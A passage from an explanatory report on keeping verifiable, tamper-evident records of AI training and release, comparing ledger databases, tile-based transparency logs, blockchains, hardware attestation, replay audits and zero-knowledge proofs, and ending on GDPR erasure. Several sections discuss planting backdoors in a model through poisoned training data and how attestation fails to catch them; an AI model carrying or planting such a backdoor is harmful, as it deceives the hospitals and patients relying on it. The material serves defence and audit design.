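The vendor can also withdraw the database. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) kept every change in a permanent journal protected by a hash chain. Vanhove (2024) reported in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL* that AWS would end support for QLDB on 31 July 2025. A developer who had built applications around QLDB complained in *Why has aws decided to abandon?*, a question on AWS's help forum, that there was very little time to move.

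AWS recommended Aurora PostgreSQL, a conventional database. AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* shows which features users would have to replace:

| Feature of QLDB | Replacement in Aurora | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent journal of all changes | Audit logs | The database keeps them for up to seven days, so users have to export them |
| A function that lists every earlier version of a record | Extra tables that receive a copy of each changed row | Users with the right permissions can edit the copies |
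| A stream of changes that users could replay from the journal | Database Activity Streams | Users cannot replay data after it expires |

Aurora's Database Activity Streams improves on QLDB in one respect by also reporting cancelled transactions. In QLDB, users could read data unnoticed by cancelling the transaction afterwards. But Aurora provides no cryptographic proof that the history is intact. Vanhove, who works for Microsoft, stresses this lack of proof while recommending Microsoft's own database, but AWS's post supports the point by describing the verifiable history as unique to QLDB.

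Users also had to convert their data from QLDB's documents into the rows and columns of an ordinary database. Noah (2025), a company that kept its internal ledger in QLDB, moved millions of records to Aurora without downtime. It wrote new data to both databases during the switch and built its own audit trail.

A customer who exported the journal and kept an old digest can still check the hash chain without Amazon's help. Developers who choose a ledger database should export the journal regularly, because a lawsuit about a model may begin after the service has closed.

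### Logs made of static files

A transparency log does not need a database. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that issues free certificates, kept its older Certificate Transparency logs in relational databases. Aas (2025) wrote in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that their annual cloud costs were "approaching seven figures". Each six-month log took up 7 to 10 TB, and a test log had failed when it reached the database's limit of 16 TiB. Users who tried to read a whole log sometimes overloaded it. When Let's Encrypt limited their requests, these users took longer to find improper certificates.

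The servers had to look up hashes and assemble a separate proof for each request. Different users usually wanted different proofs, so caching earlier answers saved little work.

Newer logs publish the Merkle tree as tiles, which are files of up to 256 neighbouring hashes. The user's software downloads the tiles it needs and works out the proof itself. A log of 65,536 entries, which the example developer would fill in less than a week, needs two levels of tiles:

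```
top tile        256 hashes, one for each bottom tile

bottom tiles    256 tiles × 256 leaf hashes  =  65,536 entries
```

To check an entry, the hospital's software downloads the top tile and the bottom tile that contains the entry's leaf hash. It calculates the lower eight hashes of the inclusion proof from the bottom tile and the upper eight from the top tile. Each tile is 8 KB, so the download is 16 KB, compared with 512 bytes for a ready-made proof, but the log's server only has to send files.

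A full tile never changes, because the entries below it never change, so web caches can keep a copy indefinitely. The operator only has to update the checkpoint and the unfinished tiles at the right-hand edge of the tree. *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, adds that a common file format lets different logs share tools, including software for witnesses.

Valsorda, who designed the tile format for certificate logs, runs a log for $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth. *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* lists the equipment needed as one server with four processor cores, 2 GB of memory and 1 to 3 TB of storage. His log held 314 GiB in June 2026. Lower operating costs matter for security because users need several independent logs. Cloudflare noted that the older design had left only six organisations running certificate logs.

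MerkleMap disputes how much tiles save. It calculates that 20 TB of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's published price, and estimates that the whole service would cost less than $20,000 on dedicated hardware. Aas attributes much of the expense to the fast disks and memory needed to answer readers' requests, which the storage price doesn't cover. MerkleMap may still be right that Let's Encrypt could have run its databases for less, but its figure for the whole service is an estimate, while Valsorda reports the cost of a working log.

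Tile logs are also fast enough for users much larger than the example developer. transparency.dev tested TesseraCT, its software for certificate logs, at up to 1,700 entries per second on Google's cloud and 10,000 on a local disk. Existing certificate logs receive about 300 per second.

The operator must not lose data that the log has already accepted. With an ordinary database, staff can restore yesterday's backup and re-enter the missing records. If they do this with a transparency log, they may sign a new history that contradicts the checkpoints from earlier in the day, so Valsorda calls backups "useless" for this purpose. Azure SQL instead labels each restored database with a new creation time and keeps the digests of the earlier one, so an auditor can see when somebody restored the database and how far back they went.

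Tiles are also ordinary files, so anyone who controls the storage can delete them. The proofs would expose the damage but not repair it. Full tiles never change, so an operator can store them in a bucket with Object Lock in compliance mode. The lock makes deletion difficult, and the log's checkpoints let outsiders verify the contents.

### Rekor's unfinished move to tiles

The second version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log for signatures, is tile-based. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, new software called Tessera would replace the older Trillian as the log's storage system. Sigstore expected this to reduce the cost of storing data and sending it to readers.

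Sigstore planned to make Rekor v2 the default within a few months of releasing it in October 2025, but now says v1 will remain the default "for the foreseeable future". Rekor v2 is running in production, but publishers have to choose it. Moving to v2 requires changes in the programs that sign and verify. The later move to signatures that can withstand quantum computers will require more changes, and Sigstore hopes to avoid disrupting users until it has to.

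NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why the developers of the AICR tool chose Rekor v2. They wanted to find any signature in the tool's name that did not belong to a planned release. Rekor v1 cannot search by the identity they use, so they would have had to read every entry. In their measurements, the log grew about 50 times faster than they could read it, so the monitor would have fallen further behind each day. Rekor v2 stores entries in files of 256, which they can download roughly 100 times as fast, so one program can keep up.

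Rekor v2 does not store attestations. Sigstore tells publishers to keep them with the software or model they describe. The small firm could use Rekor to prove that it signed an evaluation result on a certain date, but it would still need its own storage for the result.

### What consensus adds

A blockchain is a chain of hashed blocks stored on several computers, called nodes, which follow a consensus procedure to agree on each new block. A group of known organisations runs the nodes of a permissioned blockchain. Anyone can run a node on a public blockchain, and users pay a fee for each entry.

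A transparency log usually has one operator, who decides what to add next. Witnesses and users can detect some kinds of cheating afterwards. In a consensus system, the nodes must agree on an entry before it counts, and they can accept one of two conflicting entries and reject the other.

In *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2024), Xia, Zhang and colleagues made an early proposal to use a blockchain for AIBOMs. They kept the bills of materials outside the chain and recorded signed credentials about them on it. Their prototype handled 37 to 40 transactions per second and took 13.65 seconds on average to confirm an entry. Most of that delay came from the simulated local network it ran on, which they had set to produce a block every 12 seconds.

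*BladeChain* (Hafez, Ouda and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, built for inspecting aircraft engine blades. Its four members are an engine manufacturer, an airline, a maintenance company and a regulator. An AI model looks for defects in photographs, and the system records the model's name and version together with a hash of each photograph. The photographs are stored outside the chain. At least three of the four members must approve each entry, so no new records can be added if two are absent.

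BladeChain uses Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used permissioned blockchain. Hafez and colleagues rejected public blockchains because of their fees and delays, and because regulators need to know who made each entry. Their prototype orders entries using Raft, which tolerates crashed computers but not dishonest ones. This is a weakness in a system for organisations that distrust each other. The records also identify the AI model only by name and version, not by its hash.

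Other researchers have measured public blockchains. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) records the decisions of a fraud-detection model on Polygon. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, records changes that AI assistants make to computer code, using a test version of Base, a network that the company Coinbase launched on top of Ethereum. The last column applies each fee to the example developer's 3.65 million records a year:

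| System | Rate | Time to confirm an entry | Fee per entry | Yearly fees for the example developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafez and colleagues, on Fabric | 25.8 per minute | 2.1 seconds | None, but members pay for their own nodes | None |
| *Who Audits the Auditor?*, on Polygon | About 200 per minute | 3 to 5 seconds | $0.002 to $0.008 | $7,300 to $29,200 |
| Santos, on Base | Not reported | Not measured on a live network | $0.0018 to $0.0035, from a model | $6,500 to $12,700 |

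The developer makes about seven records a minute, so even BladeChain's prototype, which handled 25.8 a minute, could keep up on average. If all 10,000 arrived at once, it would need six and a half hours to record them. Hafez and colleagues ran the same workload on an ordinary PostgreSQL database, which handled 3,617 operations a minute and took 0.72 milliseconds for each write. Part of the gap may come from the test. The prototype took 2.1 seconds per write, so a program that waited for each entry before sending the next would record about 29 a minute, close to the measured rate.

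Fabric can go much faster. Hafez and colleagues cite an earlier system for aircraft spare parts that reached more than 2,000 transactions per second. Speed depends heavily on the configuration and the workload. In *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Hyperledger Fabric*, Melo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) found that block size and the rate of incoming entries could reduce throughput by 70% and make delays sixteen times as long. A consortium would need someone who can tune it.

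Fees on public blockchains are hard to predict. Santos' modelled fee is a fraction of a cent per entry, but the last entry on the test network would have cost about $0.30 at that network's price, roughly a hundred times as much. At $0.30 per entry, the developer would pay over a million dollars a year. An entry on Polygon would have cost almost $0.10 at the highest price that *Who Audits the Auditor?* recorded there.

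Space on Ethereum itself is also limited. *AME* (2026), a system for tracking who contributed to an AI model, calculates that one block has room for about 14 records of new training tasks. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so 10,000 such records a day would use about a tenth of the network's capacity. *AME* also gives a theoretical rate of 10.24 of these records per second, but 14 per block is only about 1.2 per second.

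A developer can avoid most of these costs by recording one Merkle root for many entries. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that keeps its detailed logs off the blockchain and puts only their Merkle root on it. At Santos' modelled fees, recording one root a day would cost about a dollar a year, and recording one every hour would cost $16 to $31 a year. The blockchain then serves only as an outside anchor, so the developer still needs another store for the records.

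### Rivals without a common operator

A blockchain makes most sense for competitors who need shared records but don't trust any one company to keep them. Suppose four makers of referral software agree to report faulty datasets to each other. A report that the vendor's letters contain planted ratings would embarrass every company that trained on them, so each company might want to suppress some reports. If one company ran the log, the others could prove that it had removed a report, but they could not force it to accept one.

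On a permissioned blockchain, each company would hold a full copy of the records. No company could delete a report, and if a report needed only three approvals, blocking it would take refusals from at least two of the four companies. An outside firm could run the log instead, but it might close the service, as Amazon did with QLDB. That risk is a good argument for a blockchain, provided the companies run their own nodes. If they all pay the same contractor to run them, they are still trusting a common operator.

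A transparency log with witnesses can meet most of the same need. Each company acts as a witness and refuses to countersign a checkpoint that drops a report. Each also keeps a copy of the log, which would grow by only 7.3 GB a year at the example developer's rate. To prevent one operator from ignoring a report, two or three of the companies can each run a log, and the group can accept a receipt from any of them. If the group wants three companies to approve a report, those three can sign it before anyone logs it. The companies don't have to agree on every block, so a witness that is offline for an hour causes less trouble as long as enough others can sign.

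Separate logs do not resolve conflicts between records before people act on those records. If the data vendor sold the same exclusive licence to two companies on one day, each sale could go into a different log and get a valid receipt. A blockchain could apply a rule that rejects the later sale. BladeChain relies on such rules because its software has to mark a blade as due for inspection before the airline uses it again. Most AI supply-chain records report past events, such as training runs or tests, so they rarely need such a rule.

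A consortium could also choose something between a log and a conventional blockchain. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes the software behind Azure Confidential Ledger. The software lets parties that do not trust each other govern a service through a programmable contract, and auditors can check how the parties used it. In the Azure version, Microsoft runs all the nodes as one cloud service, according to Microsoft's *Architecture*. The nodes use enclaves that limit what Microsoft can do to the records, but the members still depend on Microsoft to keep the service available.

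### Matching the storage to the user

The four situations below differ mainly in who might want to alter the records and who must be convinced that nobody did. A regulator, for example, receives records from companies that may later want them deleted, so it needs protection against deletion more than a fast public service.

| Situation | Records | Datasets and weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
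| One firm's internal audit | Ledger database, with digests in write-once storage that an outside auditor controls | The firm's own storage, with a second copy under a different administrator | Somebody has to run the verification |
| Public model hub | Tile-based log with independent witnesses | The hub's object storage, with a copy at another provider | The hub can still refuse or delay an entry |
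| Consortium of competitors | Tile-based logs run by several members, with all members as witnesses; a permissioned blockchain if they must settle conflicts in advance | Each owner keeps its own files and shares their hashes | Separate logs can hold conflicting entries, and a blockchain stops if too many members are offline |
| Regulator's archive | Write-once storage in compliance mode, in the regulator's own account, with a copy at another provider | Copies of any files that a court might need | Outsiders have to trust the regulator unless it also registers a hash of each record in a public log |

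## Can an unaltered record be false?

Immutable storage preserves a false record as faithfully as a true one.

Suppose the small firm in the hospital example pays a contractor to fine-tune version 1.0 on the contractor's own computers. The contractor signs the training record and registers it in a log with reliable witnesses. The record can still mislead the hospital in four ways:

- The contractor lies. The firm ordered three passes over the 200,000 letters, but the contractor runs one to save money and writes "three".
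- The contractor leaves something out. It also trains on 5,000 letters left over from another customer's project and doesn't mention them.
- The contractor is honest, but an intruder has tampered with its tools. The training software now loads a poisoned copy of the letters and reports the hash of the clean copy.
- All the records are true, but the model is dangerous. Somebody planted false ratings in the letters before the data vendor hashed them, so version 1.0 has a hidden backdoor and ranks any letter with a certain phrase as routine.

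The LiteLLM attack belongs to the third group. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that attackers who control a build system can add malicious code and still get valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce the file. The same is true of a training cluster. They argue that an attestation only moves the reader's trust from the artifact to whoever attests it. The hospital therefore needs to know who made the record and what they could observe.

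### A platform that writes the record itself

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, take the record out of the developer's hands. Their open-source platform trains the model and writes the AIBOM. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings through a web interface, and the platform does the rest:

1. A worker computer downloads the files into an isolated container and starts one of the platform's own training programs.
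2. During training, the platform notes the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
3. It hashes the dataset, the finished model, the test scores and the logs, and signs an in-toto attestation that links the inputs to the outputs.
4. It writes an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format, signs it with the platform's key and stores everything where the developer can read it but not change it.

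On this platform, the contractor could not run one pass and record three. It also could not use its own training script, because Vandendriessche and colleagues forbid custom code. A program that runs during training might bypass the attestation, falsify the AIBOM or alter the results before the platform hashes them. Model files can also contain code, so the platform loads them in a restricted mode.

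This rule severely limits what developers can do. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library, so the firm could not fine-tune its language model there. The platform's operators would have to vet and add each new training method.

In tests on one computer, training took from 13 seconds for 5 passes to 231 seconds for 100. Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds every time, which adds little to a long run. The researchers report that the platform reliably detects changes to finished files, as one would expect from hashes and signatures. For other threats, such as an attacker who breaks out of the container, they discuss countermeasures but give no detection rates. They acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass.

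The hospital would have to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. A dishonest contractor could still cheat. The platform makes an AIBOM for every job, but the developer decides whether to publish it, so the contractor could run ten jobs and show only the best. It could also train on the 5,000 extra letters elsewhere and upload the result as its starting model, in which case the AIBOM would contain that model's hash but not how it was trained.

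### Hardware attestation during training

Secure hardware lets the contractor run its own code and gives outsiders a way to identify that code. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the arrangement for Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The chain of trust runs from the chip's manufacturer to the training record:

1. The manufacturer gives the processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
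2. The processor loads the training software into encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and hashes the software. This hash is the software's measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement, and the GPU signs a separate report on its own state.
4. A verifier follows both signatures back to the manufacturers and compares the measurement with the expected one.
5. The training software hashes the dataset and the finished model, and signs the record with a key created inside the protected memory.

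The chip's signature covers the software, whose own signature covers the data. If the intruder changes the contractor's training program before it starts, the measurement changes too, and the hospital can reject the record.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built this into a complete system at Intel, called *Atlas*. One risk they considered was a contractor that shortens or skips training steps to save money. An Atlas program runs alongside each stage, from data preparation to deployment. It hashes every input and output and monitors the run for changes after it starts. Each stage's signed record includes the hash of the previous record, so the records form a chain from the finished model back to the data.

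The records go into a modified version of Rekor that rejects any entry without a valid signature and attestation. A verifier first checks who signed a record and whether the hashes match known good values. It then checks the hardware attestation and finally follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

In preliminary tests with two language models, BERT and the BGE reranker, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. The 2025 prototype relied on the main processor, and Spoczynski and colleagues named GPU attestation as a remaining gap. *PAL\*M* (2026) has since combined Intel's protection with attestation of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to certify properties of large models.

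Both systems assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, an assumption that has become harder to defend. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent technology, lists two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that were presented at a 2026 security conference and use a device inserted between the processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract the root attestation secret from one generation of AMD chips.

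Anyone who has extracted a chip's attestation key can sign a false record that passes every check. In the example, the contractor has a motive to do this and keeps the computers in its own building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation proves the chip is genuine but not where the machine is. It proposes adding a second signature, from a cloud provider, to show that the machine is in that provider's data centre. The firm could then require its contractor to rent such machines, so that nobody with an interest in the record could touch the hardware. The hospital would have to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker.

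### Repeating parts of the training

A verifier can also check the record against the training run itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a transcript of the run, containing the data, the code, the settings and snapshots of the weights saved during it. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the verifier uses tests that need less and repeats only a few segments.

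The first safeguard stops the developer from inventing an innocent dataset to fit a finished model. The developer has to derive the random seed for training from the data:

```
seed  =  H( H(d1) || H(d2) || ... || H(dn) || r )
```

Here d1 to dn are the training examples and r is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one letter in the dataset, the entire order changes and no longer matches the snapshots.

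The second test relies on a model doing better on data it has just seen than on comparable data it has never seen. Choi and colleagues found that this advantage peaks right after the model trains on a segment and then fades. If a snapshot shows no peak for the segment trained on just before it, the developer probably made the snapshot up. In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, testing 1% of the data was enough to detect invented snapshots. These new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

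Neither test finds undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Choi and colleagues added undeclared program code, amounting to 5% of the data, to one segment of a GPT-2 run. The second test missed it, but the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and rerunning the segment confirmed the discrepancy. They warn that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that a backdoor could too. This is a serious limitation because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

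Small additions can escape detection partly because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between repeated training runs. Computers round the result each time they add two numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Cesarano and Monperrus concluded that no outsider can expose tampering by repeating the training and comparing hashes.

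In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) overcame this problem for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, runs every calculation in a fixed order so that NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers all produce identical results. This slows the calculations somewhat. Gensyn published the data, the code and a snapshot every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step at home, and one undeclared document in that step would change the result. No volunteer can repeat the whole run alone, so the proof is complete only when volunteers have together covered every step.

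The contractor would not want to publish patients' letters, but it might show them to an auditor. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the contractor seal a record of every step before the auditor randomly chooses which ones to repeat. Sealing prevents the contractor from correcting a false step once it knows which ones the auditor will check. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of choosing at least one false step is

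```
P  =  1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. To have a 90% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200.

*ReplayAudit* tries to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual reported values more often. This shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two tests where the contractor had changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When the contractor had skipped steps, the unusual values seldom appeared where the steps were missing, and in one of these tests the audit took 38% longer than it did when steps were chosen purely at random. The prototype worked on a model with 7 billion weights.

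All these methods start from a run that the developer has declared. To detect undeclared runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes logging snapshots of weights in the data centre and requiring the developer to supply a transcript that explains each one. A snapshot without a transcript would reveal an undeclared run, but only in data centres that take part.

### Proving a training step without showing the data

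A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement could be that a particular training step, applied to a committed dataset and committed weights, produced particular new weights. The developer can commit to the data in advance.

The prover first rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. In a procedure called sumcheck, the verifier sends a random number each round, and the prover must answer with a formula consistent with its earlier answers. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a prover that gave a wrong total would almost certainly fail one of them. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

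In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues found no proof system that could handle the training of large models at a reasonable cost. The largest models with training proofs so far have 13 billion weights, and those proofs cover only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 3,000 steps would keep one GPU busy for more than eight days. That might be acceptable for a medical product that changes once a year.

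The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* took 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step and can combine the steps into one certificate, but the review lists no model size for it. Proofs that cover all of a model's weights take much longer. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times exclude some parts of a full proof. The method cannot show which letters the contractor used, but it could show whether version 1.0 recognises 96% of urgent letters.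 The firm could not tailor the model to the test letters because it would have to commit to the weights before seeing them.

### What each method reveals, costs and trusts

| Method | Who sees the data and weights | Extra cost | Whom the hospital must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-down platform | The platform's operator | About 0.4 seconds per job | The operator, and whoever holds its key |
| Secure hardware | Nobody outside the protected memory | Under 8% of training time in Atlas's preliminary tests | The chip makers, and whoever can touch the machine |
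| Repeating parts of the training | The auditor, or everyone if the developer publishes the run | 1.3% of training for the new tests of Choi and colleagues, plus any repeated segments | The auditor, unless the run is public |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Only the developer | About 1,000 times the ordinary step for LoRA | The cryptography, and whoever wrote the equations |

For the hospital's model, secure hardware in an independent data centre looks like the most practical choice today. It keeps the letters confidential and adds little to the training time. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the dependence on chip makers, but few small firms would pay for one unless forced to.

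Any of the four methods would make it hard for the contractor to claim passes it never ran. The undeclared letters are harder to catch because the contractor could train on them before or after the recorded run. The hospital should therefore check that the record starts from the hash of the published base model and ends with the hash of the model it installed. Extra training before or after the run would cause a mismatch in one of these hashes.

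None of the methods would find the false ratings planted before the vendor hashed its letters. The contractor's run would be correct, an auditor could repeat it exactly, and a zero-knowledge proof of it would be valid. *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes such data from its scope. To find the backdoor, somebody has to examine the letters or test the model's behaviour.

### A gate that checks claims before use

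In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (March 2026), Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos proposed an automatic gate that an organisation would place in front of its training and production systems. The gate checks the signed claims that come with each model or dataset. These cover training details, such as the data, code and settings, and release details, such as the file format, security scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate then admits, blocks or quarantines the artifact and records the reason.

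The paper's one worked example is an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The supplier can then sign it or repackage it in a safer format.

Tan and colleagues have so far produced a design, a list of threats and this example, but no measurements. They plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious models collected from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. The gate could usefully require a hardware attestation for every model, but if it had only the contractor's signature to check, it would accept the false "three passes". Tan and colleagues also say that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors.

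### Connecting the log to the running service

When a patient's doctor uses a model over the internet, the provider may be running different software even if the training record is true. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, addresses this problem with a public append-only log. As Apple described the design in 2024, the company logs the measurement of every software release for these servers. Each server proves with a hardware attestation which release it is running. The iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurement appears in the log, so a server with unlogged software cannot read the request.

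iPhones accept only servers whose software has been logged, which largely solves the problem of omitted records. Browsers make certification authorities log their certificates for the same reason. An Apple employee who wanted a server to copy users' requests would have to log the altered software first. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it, but if researchers overlook the copying function, iPhones will still accept the server.

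The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses similar checks to protect the model's owner. The owner can give a customer encrypted weights, and a key service releases the key only to approved software on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the customer's machine must attest to its software in response to a fresh challenge, so it cannot reuse an old attestation. OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

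The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. It runs in one ordinary program with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests pass, but they check only the software's logic and skip the GPU's signatures. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by an OPAQUE executive, adds that an approved measurement does not make software safe. The customer can export the weights if the approved program has a function for doing so.

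### Does a permanent record deter liars?

Even without any of these methods, a signed false claim stays in the log as evidence against its author. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe Certificate Transparency this way, because the signature on a false certificate proves which authority to hold responsible.

Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it. More precisely, a lie is a bad bet if

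```
chance of discovery × loss if discovered  >  gain from the lie
```

Suppose the contractor saves $2,000 by skipping two of the three passes and would lose a $40,000 contract if the firm found out. Lying loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. An auditor who checks 10 of the 200 recorded steps at random will almost certainly find one that never took place, since two-thirds of them didn't. The same audit has only a 5% chance of catching a contractor that falsified a single step.

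Deterrence works best when the claim is specific and somebody else can test it. A firm can be sued over "Version 1.0 recognised 96% of urgent letters in this test set" if it is false, but probably not over "We tested the model thoroughly", however permanent the record. The author also needs something to lose. Someone with a new account on a model hub can abandon the account, and a firm close to bankruptcy may accept a risk that a healthy one would not. If nobody reads the log, the chance of discovery may be too small to deter anyone.

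The signature on a false record sometimes points to the wrong party. At DigiNotar, an intruder issued false certificates that carried the company's signature. Similarly, a contractor will sign false records in good faith if an intruder has changed its tools. The threat of punishment may encourage the contractor to secure its computers, but it does nothing to deter the intruder.

An omission leaves no false statement to hold against anyone. The contractor never denied using the 5,000 extra letters. Permanent records may encourage such silence because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, companies that disclose more about their models may expose themselves to more liability. The hospital can make its contract conditional on a signed statement that the list of training data is complete. If it later discovers the extra letters, it can then show that the contractor signed a false statement.

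## How are permanent records corrected, erased and kept verifiable?

Suppose the small firm discovers that its contractor trained version 1.0 on 5,000 undeclared letters. The false training record has to stay in the log, so the firm registers a second statement that corrects or withdraws it, as Birkholz and colleagues recommend.

The firm could instead revoke its signing key, but that would cast doubt on every record it had signed with the key, including the true ones. A correcting entry affects only one statement. However, the false statement keeps its valid signature and receipt, so a reader also has to check for a newer statement.

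### A valid proof for a withdrawn model

On 3 March, the firm registers a release statement for version 1.0. On 10 June, it finds the backdoor and registers a withdrawal. In July, a clinic downloads the model from the hub. An attacker who controls the hub sends the clinic the weights, the March statement and its receipt, but not the withdrawal. The signature is valid, the hashes match and the inclusion proof leads to a signed root. These checks still pass after the withdrawal because adding entries to a log does not invalidate earlier proofs.

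Because the clinic can check a receipt without contacting the log, whoever delivers the files can choose which statements it sees.

Requiring a recent receipt would not protect the clinic, because the March statement is still in the log and the attacker can request a new receipt for it. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues lets a log issue a new receipt for an old statement, with a new validity period. That receipt proves that the statement is in the log but gives no information about later entries.

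The clinic could also ask for every statement about version 1.0. Whoever answers can leave one out without the clinic noticing, unless the clinic reads the whole log or the log has a tree with a fixed place for each subject. McMillion and Linker's draft standard describes such a tree for directories of public keys. This kind of tree can also prove which entry for a subject is the newest.

A simpler rule requires the firm to sign a short status statement every day, such as "On 9 June, the newest statement about version 1.0 is the release of 3 March". If the clinic rejects any status statement more than seven days old, the attacker can reuse the one from 9 June only until 16 June. The clinic's clock has to be right, since an attacker who can set it back can reuse the old statement for longer.

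A shorter limit reveals a withdrawal sooner but makes the clinic more dependent on the firm. With a one-day limit, a weekend failure of the firm's server would block every customer. If a hospital already using the model shut it down over a missing status statement, it might delay more urgent letters than it saved. The hospital could instead block new installations and alert its staff.

### The right to erasure

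A correction leaves the original in place, which is a problem when the original contains personal data. Suppose one of the 200,000 supposedly anonymised letters still names a child, and the firm's tester quoted that letter in an evaluation result. The child's mother asks the firm to erase the child's data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

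The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), an organisation cannot excuse a failure to delete personal data by claiming that the ledger makes deletion technically impossible. It has to plan for erasure before it writes anything, and if it did not, it may have to delete the whole blockchain. It also cannot assume it may keep personal data for as long as the blockchain exists. The EDPB adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, very little had changed since the April 2025 draft.

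A transparency log with one operator is not quite what the EDPB means by a blockchain, and parts of its guidelines do not cover ledgers that a single organisation controls. The GDPR still applies to any personal data in such a log, and the technical remedies work the same way.

The guidelines also cover people's right to have wrong data corrected. Sometimes a later entry that cancels the earlier one is enough. If the wrong data itself must be erased, the firm faces the same difficulty as with the mother's request.

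### Deleting the data but keeping the entry

The EDPB prefers organisations to keep personal data outside the ledger. The tester could have written "letter 48,213" in the evaluation result and left the letter on the firm's server, where the firm can delete it. The reference remains personal data as long as some list connects the number to the child. The data vendor and the second company that bought the letters also have to delete their copies. Another weakness of a bare reference is that nobody can tell whether the firm swapped letter 48,213 for another before an auditor saw it.

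A hash closes that gap, but a computer that tries ten million guesses a second could find an eight-digit patient number from its ordinary hash within ten seconds. The firm should therefore hash each record with a different long random value, called a salt, as the image company did with its pictures, and keep the salt off the log. To erase the record, the firm deletes the letter and the salt. The leaf stays in the tree, so the proofs for all other entries still work, but nobody can connect the leaf to the child.

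Deleting the salt doesn't work if anyone else has kept a copy. An auditor who checked the letter needed the salt, so the firm has to know who received it and get them to delete it too. If all 200,000 letters shared one salt, deleting it for one child would make the other 199,999 hashes impossible to check.

The EDPB also suggests a "perfectly hiding" commitment. A well-known example, the Pedersen commitment, has the form

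c = g<sup>m</sup> · h<sup>r</sup>

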